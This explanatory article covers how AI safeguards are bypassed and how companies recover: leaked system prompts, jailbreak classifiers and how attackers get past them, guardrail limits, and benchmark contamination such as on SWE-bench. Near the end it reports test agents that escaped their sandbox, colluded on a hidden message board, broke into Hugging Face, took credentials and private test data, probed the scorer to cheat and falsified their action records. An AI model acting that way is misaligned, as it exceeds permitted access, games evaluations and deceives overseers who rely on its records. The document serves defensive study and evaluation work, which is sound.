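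The improved version relies on the model to follow an instruction during an attack, when models are least reliable. Even so, a marker is one of the few measures that can still be useful after a leak. Vigil generates a new string for each conversation. If the developer keeps a record of these strings and one later appears in a published prompt, the developer can identify the conversation the prompt leaked from, and perhaps the account and date.

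A watermark in a system prompt can help its owner show that a rival is using a stolen copy. *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a few specially chosen tokens to the prompt and gives the owner a secret test query. If an application runs on the stolen prompt, the query makes it produce a distinctive repeating pattern. The output's average similarity to the expected pattern was 99.3%, and the watermark reduced the prompt's accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than 0.6 percentage points. The owner could use the result to support a legal claim. But the owner must add the watermark before the theft and needs access to the model's weights to design it, which rules out most commercial models. The watermark also doesn't help against an attacker who only wanted to know the rules in the prompt.

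### Companies that publish their prompts

Anthropic and xAI avoid much of this problem by publishing their own chatbots' system prompts. Anthropic began in August 2024 with prompts for three Claude models (Willison, 2024). Its *System prompts* page now lists dated versions for the Claude website and mobile apps, but not the prompts that developers write when they use Claude through its programming interface. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* reported that the company planned to publish prompts regularly but gave no reason for doing so. Willison thought the prompts were useful documentation that the companies had not provided elsewhere.

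xAI did give a reason. On 14 May 2025 someone changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around the company's review process. xAI then said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review and comment on every change, according to IT-Online. It also promised stricter internal checks.

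In February 2025, users who read Grok's prompt noticed an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI removed it after users complained. Publishing the prompt therefore helped the company notice and reverse a harmful change. This only works if the published prompt is the one the company uses, which readers cannot easily check.

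### The case for keeping a prompt secret

Some prompts are expensive to produce because a company may use an automated search to find the wording that makes a model perform best, which takes computing time, expert knowledge and test data. Jawad and Brunel describe such a prompt as a product's "secret sauce", and Yang and colleagues found that every prompt they extracted revealed enough for a rival to copy the application's main functions. If an optimised prompt leaks, the company can pay to develop another, but the leaked one will still work for a rival. The rival's advantage may not last, because heavily optimised prompts often work poorly on other models and may lose their value when the companies upgrade their models.

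Secrecy also matters for rules that detect abuse. On one platform, Yang and colleagues extracted prompts containing the platform's own rules for recognising attacks on the model, which would help attackers evade detection. Enforcing a rule in code does not remove the need for secrecy. If Larkfield investigates customers who claim more than three refunds in 60 days, a fraudster who knows this will stop at three, even though the program applies the rule perfectly.

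Larkfield can keep the detection rule in the refund program and out of the prompt, so that the model cannot reveal it. A fraudster could still discover the rule by trial and error, but each attempt would risk an investigation. Larkfield could also have staff review a random 10% of claims under $200. It could publish this policy but keep the selected claims secret. A fraudster who made 20 false claims under $200 would have an 88% chance of at least one review.

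## Classifiers that attackers have learned to bypass

AI companies often use a classifier for judgements that ordinary code cannot make, such as whether an answer would help someone make a nerve agent. The classifier runs alongside the main model and scores how harmful each conversation is, and the company's software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Attackers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. When a jailbreak gets past the classifier, the company usually has to retrain the classifier, because there is no key to replace.

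### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", which lists in ordinary language the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. Acquiring restricted chemicals is on the first list, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the second.
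2. A language model without safety training writes questions that cover both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software makes these examples more varied, for instance by translating and paraphrasing them. Another model writes new attacks based on known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers fine-tune language models on all this material, meaning that they train existing models further. They add a large pool of harmless queries so that the classifiers learn not to block too much.

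One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. The output classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. If a new danger emerges, the researchers can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers on them.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to succeed, but a software bug had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A bug like that is much easier to fix permanently than a weakness in how the classifier identifies harmful text.

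The early version also refused too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary queries and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Further testing found new ways to bypass these classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response. The company first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. This was harder to bypass but took 50% more compute to run, so the company looked for a way to use it on fewer conversations.

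The first stage of the final system is a linear probe. As the main model writes, it computes many internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. This takes almost no extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for one 27-billion-parameter model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

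The probe checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the second stage, a version of the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned as an exchange classifier. The system then blocks the answer or lets it through based on a weighted average of the two scores. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one uses some computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal.

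Anthropic paid people to attack each design using eight forbidden questions. In the table, a bypass is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | Serious bypasses per million attack queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
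| One exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is clear, but the evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious bypass in about 198,000 queries. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the reward programme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, also broke the third design more thoroughly than anyone in the programme had. The results therefore indicate how much work a bypass takes, but do not rule out other bypasses.

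### Three kinds of compromise

The least serious compromise is a single bypass, a prompt that gets an answer to one forbidden question. The company can block that prompt and minor variations of it.

A general bypass method is worse than one that works on a single question. Sharma and colleagues call a method a universal jailbreak if it reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They focus on these because making a weapon involves many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs a method that works every time. Blocking the prompts the company has already found does not help much, since the attacker can apply the same method to a new question.

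An attacker might also steal the classifier. They could then test unlimited prompts on their own computer without the company seeing the failures. They could also use white-box attacks, which use the classifier's weights to calculate how to change an input so that it gets a lower score. The company cannot get the copy back, and the attacker could still use it to predict fairly well how a replacement that makes similar judgements will score an input. A stolen probe is less useful on its own, because it works only on the activations of the model it guards, so the thief would need that model's weights too.

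Some classifiers are public from the start. Anyone can download Meta's Llama Guard, for example, so a company that relies on it should assume that attackers have practised on a copy.

### Repairing a classifier

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that companies plan for bypasses instead of trying to build a classifier that withstands every attack. Even the best defences, they noted, had sometimes failed within hours of release. Their alternative is to watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples, block the whole class. A full repair goes roughly like this:

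1. The company notices the bypass. The classifier missed it, so the warning has to come from elsewhere, such as a slower review of past answers or an outside researcher claiming a reward.
2. Staff collect examples of the attack and confirm that they worked.
3. A language model writes variants of each example that apply the same technique to other harmful requests.
4. Engineers fine-tune the classifier on the examples, the variants and a set of harmless queries.
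5. They test the new version on ordinary queries, and adjust its threshold if it refuses too many.
6. They put the new version into service and withdraw the old one.

The fifth step matters because a company can make any classifier look more secure by having it block more. Blocking more can endanger users as well as inconvenience them, since an overcautious classifier may withhold a warning about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

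Peng and colleagues tested the central steps with six jailbreak techniques, three language models and Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. They compared five ways of adapting the defence, and fine-tuning the classifier worked best. After training on one successful example of each technique, plus the generated variants, the classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold. It reduced the success rate of modified versions of the techniques, which it had not trained on, more than 15-fold. It refused only slightly more harmless queries than before.

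When the classifier trained only on the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average across both tests. With 1,000 generated variants of each technique, this fell to about 1.3%. Another of the five methods had a language model write text-matching rules to catch the attacks. These rules also worked well against the original techniques, but lost much more of their effect against modified ones. Text-matching rules can therefore stop a single bypass, but they are a poor defence against a general method.

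The experiment was easier than a real repair in one important respect, because the researchers chose the modified attacks in advance and nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how a company responds might design attacks to exploit that response.

### Retraining every week

As with a stolen key, an attacker can exploit a bypass until the defender notices it and finishes the repair. Regular retraining could shorten this period if it can train the classifier on new attacks before anyone reports them.

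In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreak detectors on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later. They then tried retraining the detector every week. At the end of each week, it labelled that week's queries as harmful or harmless, and they trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct.

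Over the whole period, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the original, when both wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries. The retrained detector did as well as one trained each week on correct labels. Training on its own labels worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector could still recognise most of the following week's attacks, and it learned from them the features it would need the week after.

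This depended on a good start and frequent updates. When Piet and colleagues used one week of correctly labelled data instead of a month, and retrained monthly, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks. Without any retraining it caught 95.5%. (Both figures allow 0.3% false alarms.)

The data also suited the method, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 distinct prompts combined with different harmful requests. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. The results are good evidence that retraining can keep up with jailbreaks that people share online, but weak evidence about an attacker trying to defeat one particular company's classifier.

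Self-labelling can fail when an attack is very different from those in the training data, because the detector may label it harmless and then train on that mistake. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the training data. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

To find such attacks, they built a second system, called active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does:

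1. It picks out a query that received a harmful answer.
2. It separates the harmful request from the rest of the query.
3. It puts ten other harmful requests in place of the original, one at a time, and sends each version to a language model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the rest of the query is probably a general method of bypass.

Active monitoring caught 51% of one unfamiliar kind of attack and 79% of the other, but it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless queries. A service with a million harmless queries a day would have about 10,000 false alarms, far too many to block automatically. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the detector's training data. Active monitoring starts from a harmful answer, so it may flag an attack only after the attacker has read that answer.

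### Why retraining is weaker than changing a key

A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can withdraw the old version immediately, just as it can cancel an access key. But while a new random key is unrelated to the old one, a retrained classifier has to block the same harmful answers and allow the same harmless ones, and it learns from much the same examples. If an attack exploits a gap in the old training data and the new data has the same gap, the attack will probably work on the new classifier too.

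Cunningham and colleagues found signs of such shared weaknesses when they compared classifiers on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks. Two classifiers fine-tuned from different language models, but on the same data, tended to rank the attempts similarly, so averaging their scores improved robustness only modestly. The probe's scores were less similar to the larger classifier's, and combining the two helped much more. The experiment compared classifiers that work side by side, not successive versions of one classifier. But successive versions usually share a design as well as most of their data, so they may well have even more in common.

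*Rapid Response* reports a 15-fold reduction in attack success, which still leaves attackers some chance of getting through. Suppose modified versions of a jailbreak worked half the time before the company retrained its classifier, and now work one time in 30. An attacker who can generate new versions automatically will need 30 attempts on average instead of two. That is a real improvement, especially if the company watches for failed attempts and closes the accounts behind them. It is still a weaker recovery than replacing a stolen key with a new random one, which would leave the thief no realistic chance of getting in.

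A company can get more independence by changing the kind of evidence its classifier uses, as Anthropic did by adding the probe, or by keeping a different defence in reserve. Retraining the same design on a few thousand extra examples provides much less independence.

### Forgetting earlier attacks

Retraining can also undo earlier repairs. Dai and colleagues (2024) define adversarial resilience on the assumption that attackers keep every attack they discover, so an updated model must resist the old attacks as well as the new one. They identify forgetting as one of several obstacles to this. Another is that the defender may have only a few examples of a new attack, without reliable labels. An attacker who knows that the company trains on users' queries could also send misleading ones to damage the next version, an attack called poisoning.

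Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured forgetting in image classifiers. They introduced four kinds of attack one after another, and fine-tuned the classifier each time. The table shows how often it correctly identified pictures altered by the second attack:

| Stage | Training on the newest attack only | Newest attack only, with regularisation | All known attacks, with regularisation |
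|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the second attack | 2.1% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| After training on the second attack | 54.5% | 61.5% | 65.1% |
| After the third attack | 11.2% | 47.3% | 61.6% |
| After the fourth attack | 3.9% | 25.8% | 58.5% |

A classifier trained only on the newest attack learned to resist the second attack, then lost almost all of that resistance over the next two updates. An attacker who had saved the second attack could then have reused it almost as successfully as at first.

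Regularisation means adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise. Here the classifier h turns a picture x into a list of raw scores, one for each category. The penalty is the average, over the training pictures, of

max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

where x′ ranges over all the versions of x that the attack could produce. It measures how far the attack can move the scores. The paper proves that the gap between a model's losses (its average errors) on two attacks is limited by the sum of these distances for both, multiplied by a constant, plus a small allowance for sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, the classifier cannot do well against one and very badly against the other.

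Regularisation reduced forgetting, and training on a mixture of all the known attacks reduced it further. Each update of this kind took about three hours, while training a new classifier on all four attacks took 13 to 61 hours, depending on the method. Even so, the final classifier withstood all four attacks on only 34.9% of images. On two other image collections, training from scratch worked better than updating.

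These were small image classifiers, so a classifier that reads text is unlikely to show the same percentages. But the result supports keeping every known attack in the training data and testing each new version against all of them before release. Piet and colleagues also kept the old data for their detector, although they warn that the growing collection could eventually make retraining expensive.

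### Whether guardrails can ever be complete

Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no update can remove every weakness. The paper extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no consistent, finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement about arithmetic. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and the following month NIST announced it as a proof that a fixed set of guardrails cannot be robust against every adversarial prompt.

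The proof considers a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. It runs as follows:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
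3. Suppose the checker could confirm this statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt.
4. The search program consists of a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits. But it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction.
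5. The checker can therefore never confirm any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the proof. The facts the checker cannot confirm concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing this length. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "anthrax" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, but a simple text search can block exactly those prompts.

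Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, establish more exactly when a perfect guardrail is possible. For a model that could produce any text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a given output breaks it. The "anthrax" rule is decidable, but a rule against any computer program that would do a certain kind of harm when run is undecidable, because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program.

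For an undecidable policy, every guardrail makes infinitely many mistakes. These mistakes need not help an attacker, because a guardrail that blocks everything lets nothing harmful through. But the company cannot build a guardrail that blocks everything harmful and allows everything harmless.

This result also applies to guardrails that a company keeps updating. If the policy is undecidable, every version still makes infinitely many mistakes. If a version made only finitely many, the company could list and correct them all, and the resulting guardrail would be perfect, which is impossible for such a policy.

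However, a classifier can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a very low error rate in practice. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error, and the remaining mistakes might all involve texts that nobody will ever write. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that updating is futile. Real models also limit the length of prompts and answers, so the number of possible texts is finite and a complete list of forbidden ones could exist in principle. But Vassilev notes that testing every possible prompt would take more resources than there are on Earth.

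Vassilev's advice is sound even without the disputed step. He notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a bypass, and that prompts which worked against an old policy may fail against a new one. He recommends searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails before others can exploit them. In its announcement, NIST adds that organisations should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an exploit occurs. The aim is to make finding new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

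No one can prove mathematically whether a company has reached that point, but measuring how long attackers take to find a bypass gives some idea. The one serious bypass of Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find. A determined group could easily spend that long, although this bypass did not work on all eight questions and the other attackers found nothing as serious.

Amer and colleagues also show that some policies about actions are easier to enforce than policies about text. A monitor can enforce a policy exactly if the policy names the forbidden actions and the monitor sees each action before it happens and can stop it. The shoe shop's refund program works this way.

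### Answers the attacker keeps

Retraining the classifier stops a bypass from producing more answers, but the company cannot withdraw the answers it has already given. If it still has its logs, it can search them to find out what the attacker learned.

Peng and colleagues therefore think rapid response works best when each failure does little harm, and that it may be inadequate on its own when a single answer could do a lot of harm. Rapid response also helps more when an attacker needs many answers. If a project requires 200 answers spread evenly over eight weeks, and the company blocks the bypass after one week, the attacker has about 25 answers and has to find another way to get the rest. If the project requires only ten answers, the attacker can collect them all in an afternoon, before the company blocks the bypass.

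Some of the answers an attacker gets through a jailbreak may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tested how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but this fell to 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. A novice might not be able to tell which answers to trust. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less, so a company should not count on wrong answers for protection.

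The attacker also keeps the technique, which may work on other companies' models. Vassilev says in NIST's announcement that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system that shares it. A company that discovers a general bypass can reduce this harm by warning other developers privately while it retrains its own classifier.

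## Exposed evaluation sets

A company has to test a retrained classifier before putting it into service, and the test can be compromised too. An evaluation set is an indirect safeguard, because companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protections to give it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that test results inform decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and that a flawed test can misrepresent a safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If the model got a score from memory, any part of the argument that relies on that score fails.

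### How questions and answers get out

Researchers often publish a test's questions and answers so that others can repeat their results and look for errors. AI developers collect training text from much of the public web, so a published test is likely to end up in the training data, along with papers and forum posts that quote it. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat. If researchers built the test from public material, the answers may have been online before the test existed.

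Repeated scoring can make a test unreliable even if the questions stay secret. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions and its owner reports the exact score each time. A developer who changes one answer and resubmits can tell from the score whether the change was right, so about 500 submissions reveal the whole answer key. An honest developer can also get an inflated score by accident. If they test 100 versions of a model that would each average 50% on questions like these, and the scores vary independently, the best version will score about 55.6% on average. The extra 5.6 points are luck, and the developer would lose them on a different test.

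A model can also find the answers while taking the test. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI guards against this in a programming test by cutting off the model's network access and deleting the later part of each software project's history, which contains the human programmer's solution.

### What memorised answers do to a score

Suppose a model can truly solve 50% of the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to 30% of them, chosen without regard to difficulty. It gets all the memorised questions right and half of the rest, so its score is

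0.7 × 50% + 30% = 65%

A model that can solve a fraction p of the questions and has memorised the answers to a fraction m of the set scores (1 − m)p + m. Memorising raises weak models' scores most. With m at 30%, a model that can solve 20% of the questions scores 44% and one that can solve 90% scores 93%, so a true difference of 70 points shrinks to 49.

On tests where a high score indicates safety, contamination can make an unsafe model look safe. Suppose a company releases a model only if it refuses at least 95% of a set of harmful requests. A model that refuses 93% of requests it hasn't seen, but has memorised the right response to 30% of the set, scores 95.1% and passes.

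On a test of dangerous skills, such as planning a cyberattack, a higher score means the model is more dangerous, so contamination exaggerates the danger. A company that adds strict safeguards at 60% would add them to the model that scores 65% but can really solve only half the questions. This wastes money and may inconvenience users, but it errs on the safe side. Broken questions that reject correct answers make a capable model look less dangerous than it is.

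If the company knew m, it could calculate the true ability from the score s as (s − m)/(1 − m), but it rarely knows m. If it knows only that m is between 10% and 40%, a score of 65% could mean a true ability anywhere from 42% to 61%.

The owner of a test can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. With 500 old and 500 new questions, the owner would notice a gap of 15 points, which is nearly five times the standard error. But if the model had memorised only 5% of the old set, the gap would be 2.5 points, and the owner would need about 3,200 old and 3,200 new questions for it to reach twice the standard error. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison, using new problems modelled on a popular public set. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some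 models, while many of the leading ones showed little sign of contamination.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, and AI companies widely used it to report their progress. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before a human fixed it, and writes its own fix. The fix must pass all of the task's tests, which the model has not seen. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older version of the set, and OpenAI chose the 500 from those that passed the review.

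In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI looked for flawed tests by auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the human's solution and so rejected other correct ones. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

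The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones that o3 found hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set of 500, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

A flawed task can partly test whether a model has memorized the human-written solution. In one case, the hidden tests used a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail, while a model that had seen the original fix could supply the right name.

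GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. This makes the rise hard to interpret, though it does not prove that the rise came from memory. On one of the tasks, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description left out, and placed it in roughly the right version of the software. The project's public release notes describe that parameter, so the model could have learned of it even if OpenAI had removed every copy of the benchmark from the training data.

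OpenAI then checked three models for memorised answers: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task and its solution and could question each model for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much the replies revealed, and a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced details of a task and its fix from little more than the task's identification number. These examples are strong evidence that all three had seen some of the tasks in training. But OpenAI published no overall percentage, so nobody can use the examples to correct the scores.

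### The recommended replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic programming tasks. It had run the same check for memorised answers on that set and found fewer, milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

Later in 2026 OpenAI audited the new set as well. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks that might be faulty, and OpenAI had them reviewed twice. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

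The best model's 80.3% pass rate means it passed about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The model may have passed others by guessing well or from memory, and the pass rate alone cannot show which.

Unlike a new random key, a new test takes months to write. Its owner may find out that it doesn't measure what it should only after people have relied on it. Publishing tests helped reveal such flaws because outsiders could examine the tasks. OpenAI also found that newer AI models made flaws much easier to detect, so the owner of a new test can now check it more thoroughly before release.

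### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software security flaws. In each task, the model has to exploit a particular flaw to obtain a secret code called a flag. According to Willison, a paper describing ExploitGym had come out on 11 May.

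OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. It was running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents should have had no access to the internet or to each other. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

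OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

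The agents already had the answers, and according to Greenblatt (2026), they had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task within four hours of starting. But the public paper had led them to expect that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scoring software worked, and less at stealing answers.

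OpenAI put more weight on the answers in its own accounts. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. In August it still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but agreed that many agents carried on because of their beliefs about the scorer. Those beliefs were wrong, because OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. The attack therefore did nothing for their scores. The outside researchers' conclusion about motive seems better supported than OpenAI's first announcement, since they worked from more than a thousand transcripts. However, they had little time, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

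The agents copied private evaluation material as well as passwords and other credentials. OpenAI's technical report lists a 731-megabyte private file from CyberGym, a related set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents also placed an encrypted copy of a smaller CyberGym archive in a public dataset, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied a few rows of another private dataset to a public one.

In a separate step on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, and took control of part of the live test system. The outside investigation covered events only to 13 July, so the evidence for this step comes from OpenAI alone.

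OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided the test could continue. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later.

### What the companies could replace

Both companies could replace the parts that controlled access. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, rebuilt its cluster, and locked away the research model's weights.

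The evaluation material is harder to recover. Hugging Face can delete a private file from a public dataset, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. The owners of CyberGym can write new tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents also gathered some information about OpenAI's scorer. OpenAI can rewrite it, but the new scorer still has to reward the same behaviour, so an agent that had learned how the old one worked would know much of what the new one rewards, as with the shoe shop's refund rule.

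A model's weights do not change while it takes a test, so the agents did not permanently learn what they read. But the information remains in their messages, files and transcripts. If a developer later trained a model on those records, the new model could learn the answers and the methods of cheating. The developer therefore has to keep these records out of its training data.

The transcripts are also imperfect evidence of which results to trust. The agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions because they expected the scorer to read it. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

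### Keeping questions out of training data

Many dataset authors put a long random marker string, often called a canary string, in every file, along with a request that AI developers exclude any document containing it from their training data. A developer can search billions of documents for the string automatically, without knowing what the test is about. The marker strings in system prompts serve a different purpose.

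This works only if developers run the search and delete what they find. The search also misses copies without the string, such as a translation or a blog post that quotes three of the questions. Adding such a string to the SWE-bench files could not have protected the tasks, because the original bug reports and fixes were already on the projects' public pages without it.

The string can also help reveal contamination. A model is extremely unlikely to guess a long random string, so if it can complete one from the first few characters, it has probably seen the string in training. That does not prove it saw the questions, since the string may also appear on web pages that discuss the marker. A model that cannot complete the string may still have seen copies of the questions that did not include it.

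OpenAI recommends protecting published test files with a password as well. Web crawlers usually do not open such files, even if the password is printed beside them, but a person can open them and may post the contents elsewhere.

### Private and newly written questions

The owner of a test can keep it private and score models on request. However, if a model runs on its developer's servers, the owner has to send the questions there, and the developer could record them. A contract can forbid this, but the owner may not be able to tell whether the developer complies. Running the model on a machine the owner controls would avoid the problem, but then the developer would have to trust the owner with the weights. The CyberGym files also show that a private set can be exposed if the service storing it is insecure.

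Secrecy makes a test harder to check. If SWE-bench Verified had been private, its owner might have found the flawed tests, but nobody else could have. One compromise is to publish some questions so that outsiders can judge their quality, and keep the rest secret for scoring. This works best if the owner assigns questions to the two groups at random, because the share of flawed questions in the public group then indicates the share in the secret one.

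Questions written after a developer finished collecting training data cannot be in that data. But they are new for only one generation of models, and good ones are expensive. OpenAI cites GDPval, for which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, and describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

Software can produce questions with less effort by filling in a template. If a word problem contains three numbers and each can take 100 values, the template yields a million versions, and memorising the answer to one does not give the answer to another. But a model that has learned the template's method can solve all million, so as a measure of general ability they are worth little more than one question.

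### The reusable holdout

None of these methods prevents developers from learning about a secret test through its scores. Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed a way to score many submissions on the same secret data while revealing very little about it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, requires two sets of questions of the same kind. Developers have the practice set, and the owner keeps the other, called the holdout, secret. The owner also chooses a threshold T and a budget B. For each submission, the algorithm does the following:

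1. It computes the model's average score on both sets.
2. It compares the difference between them with T plus some random noise.
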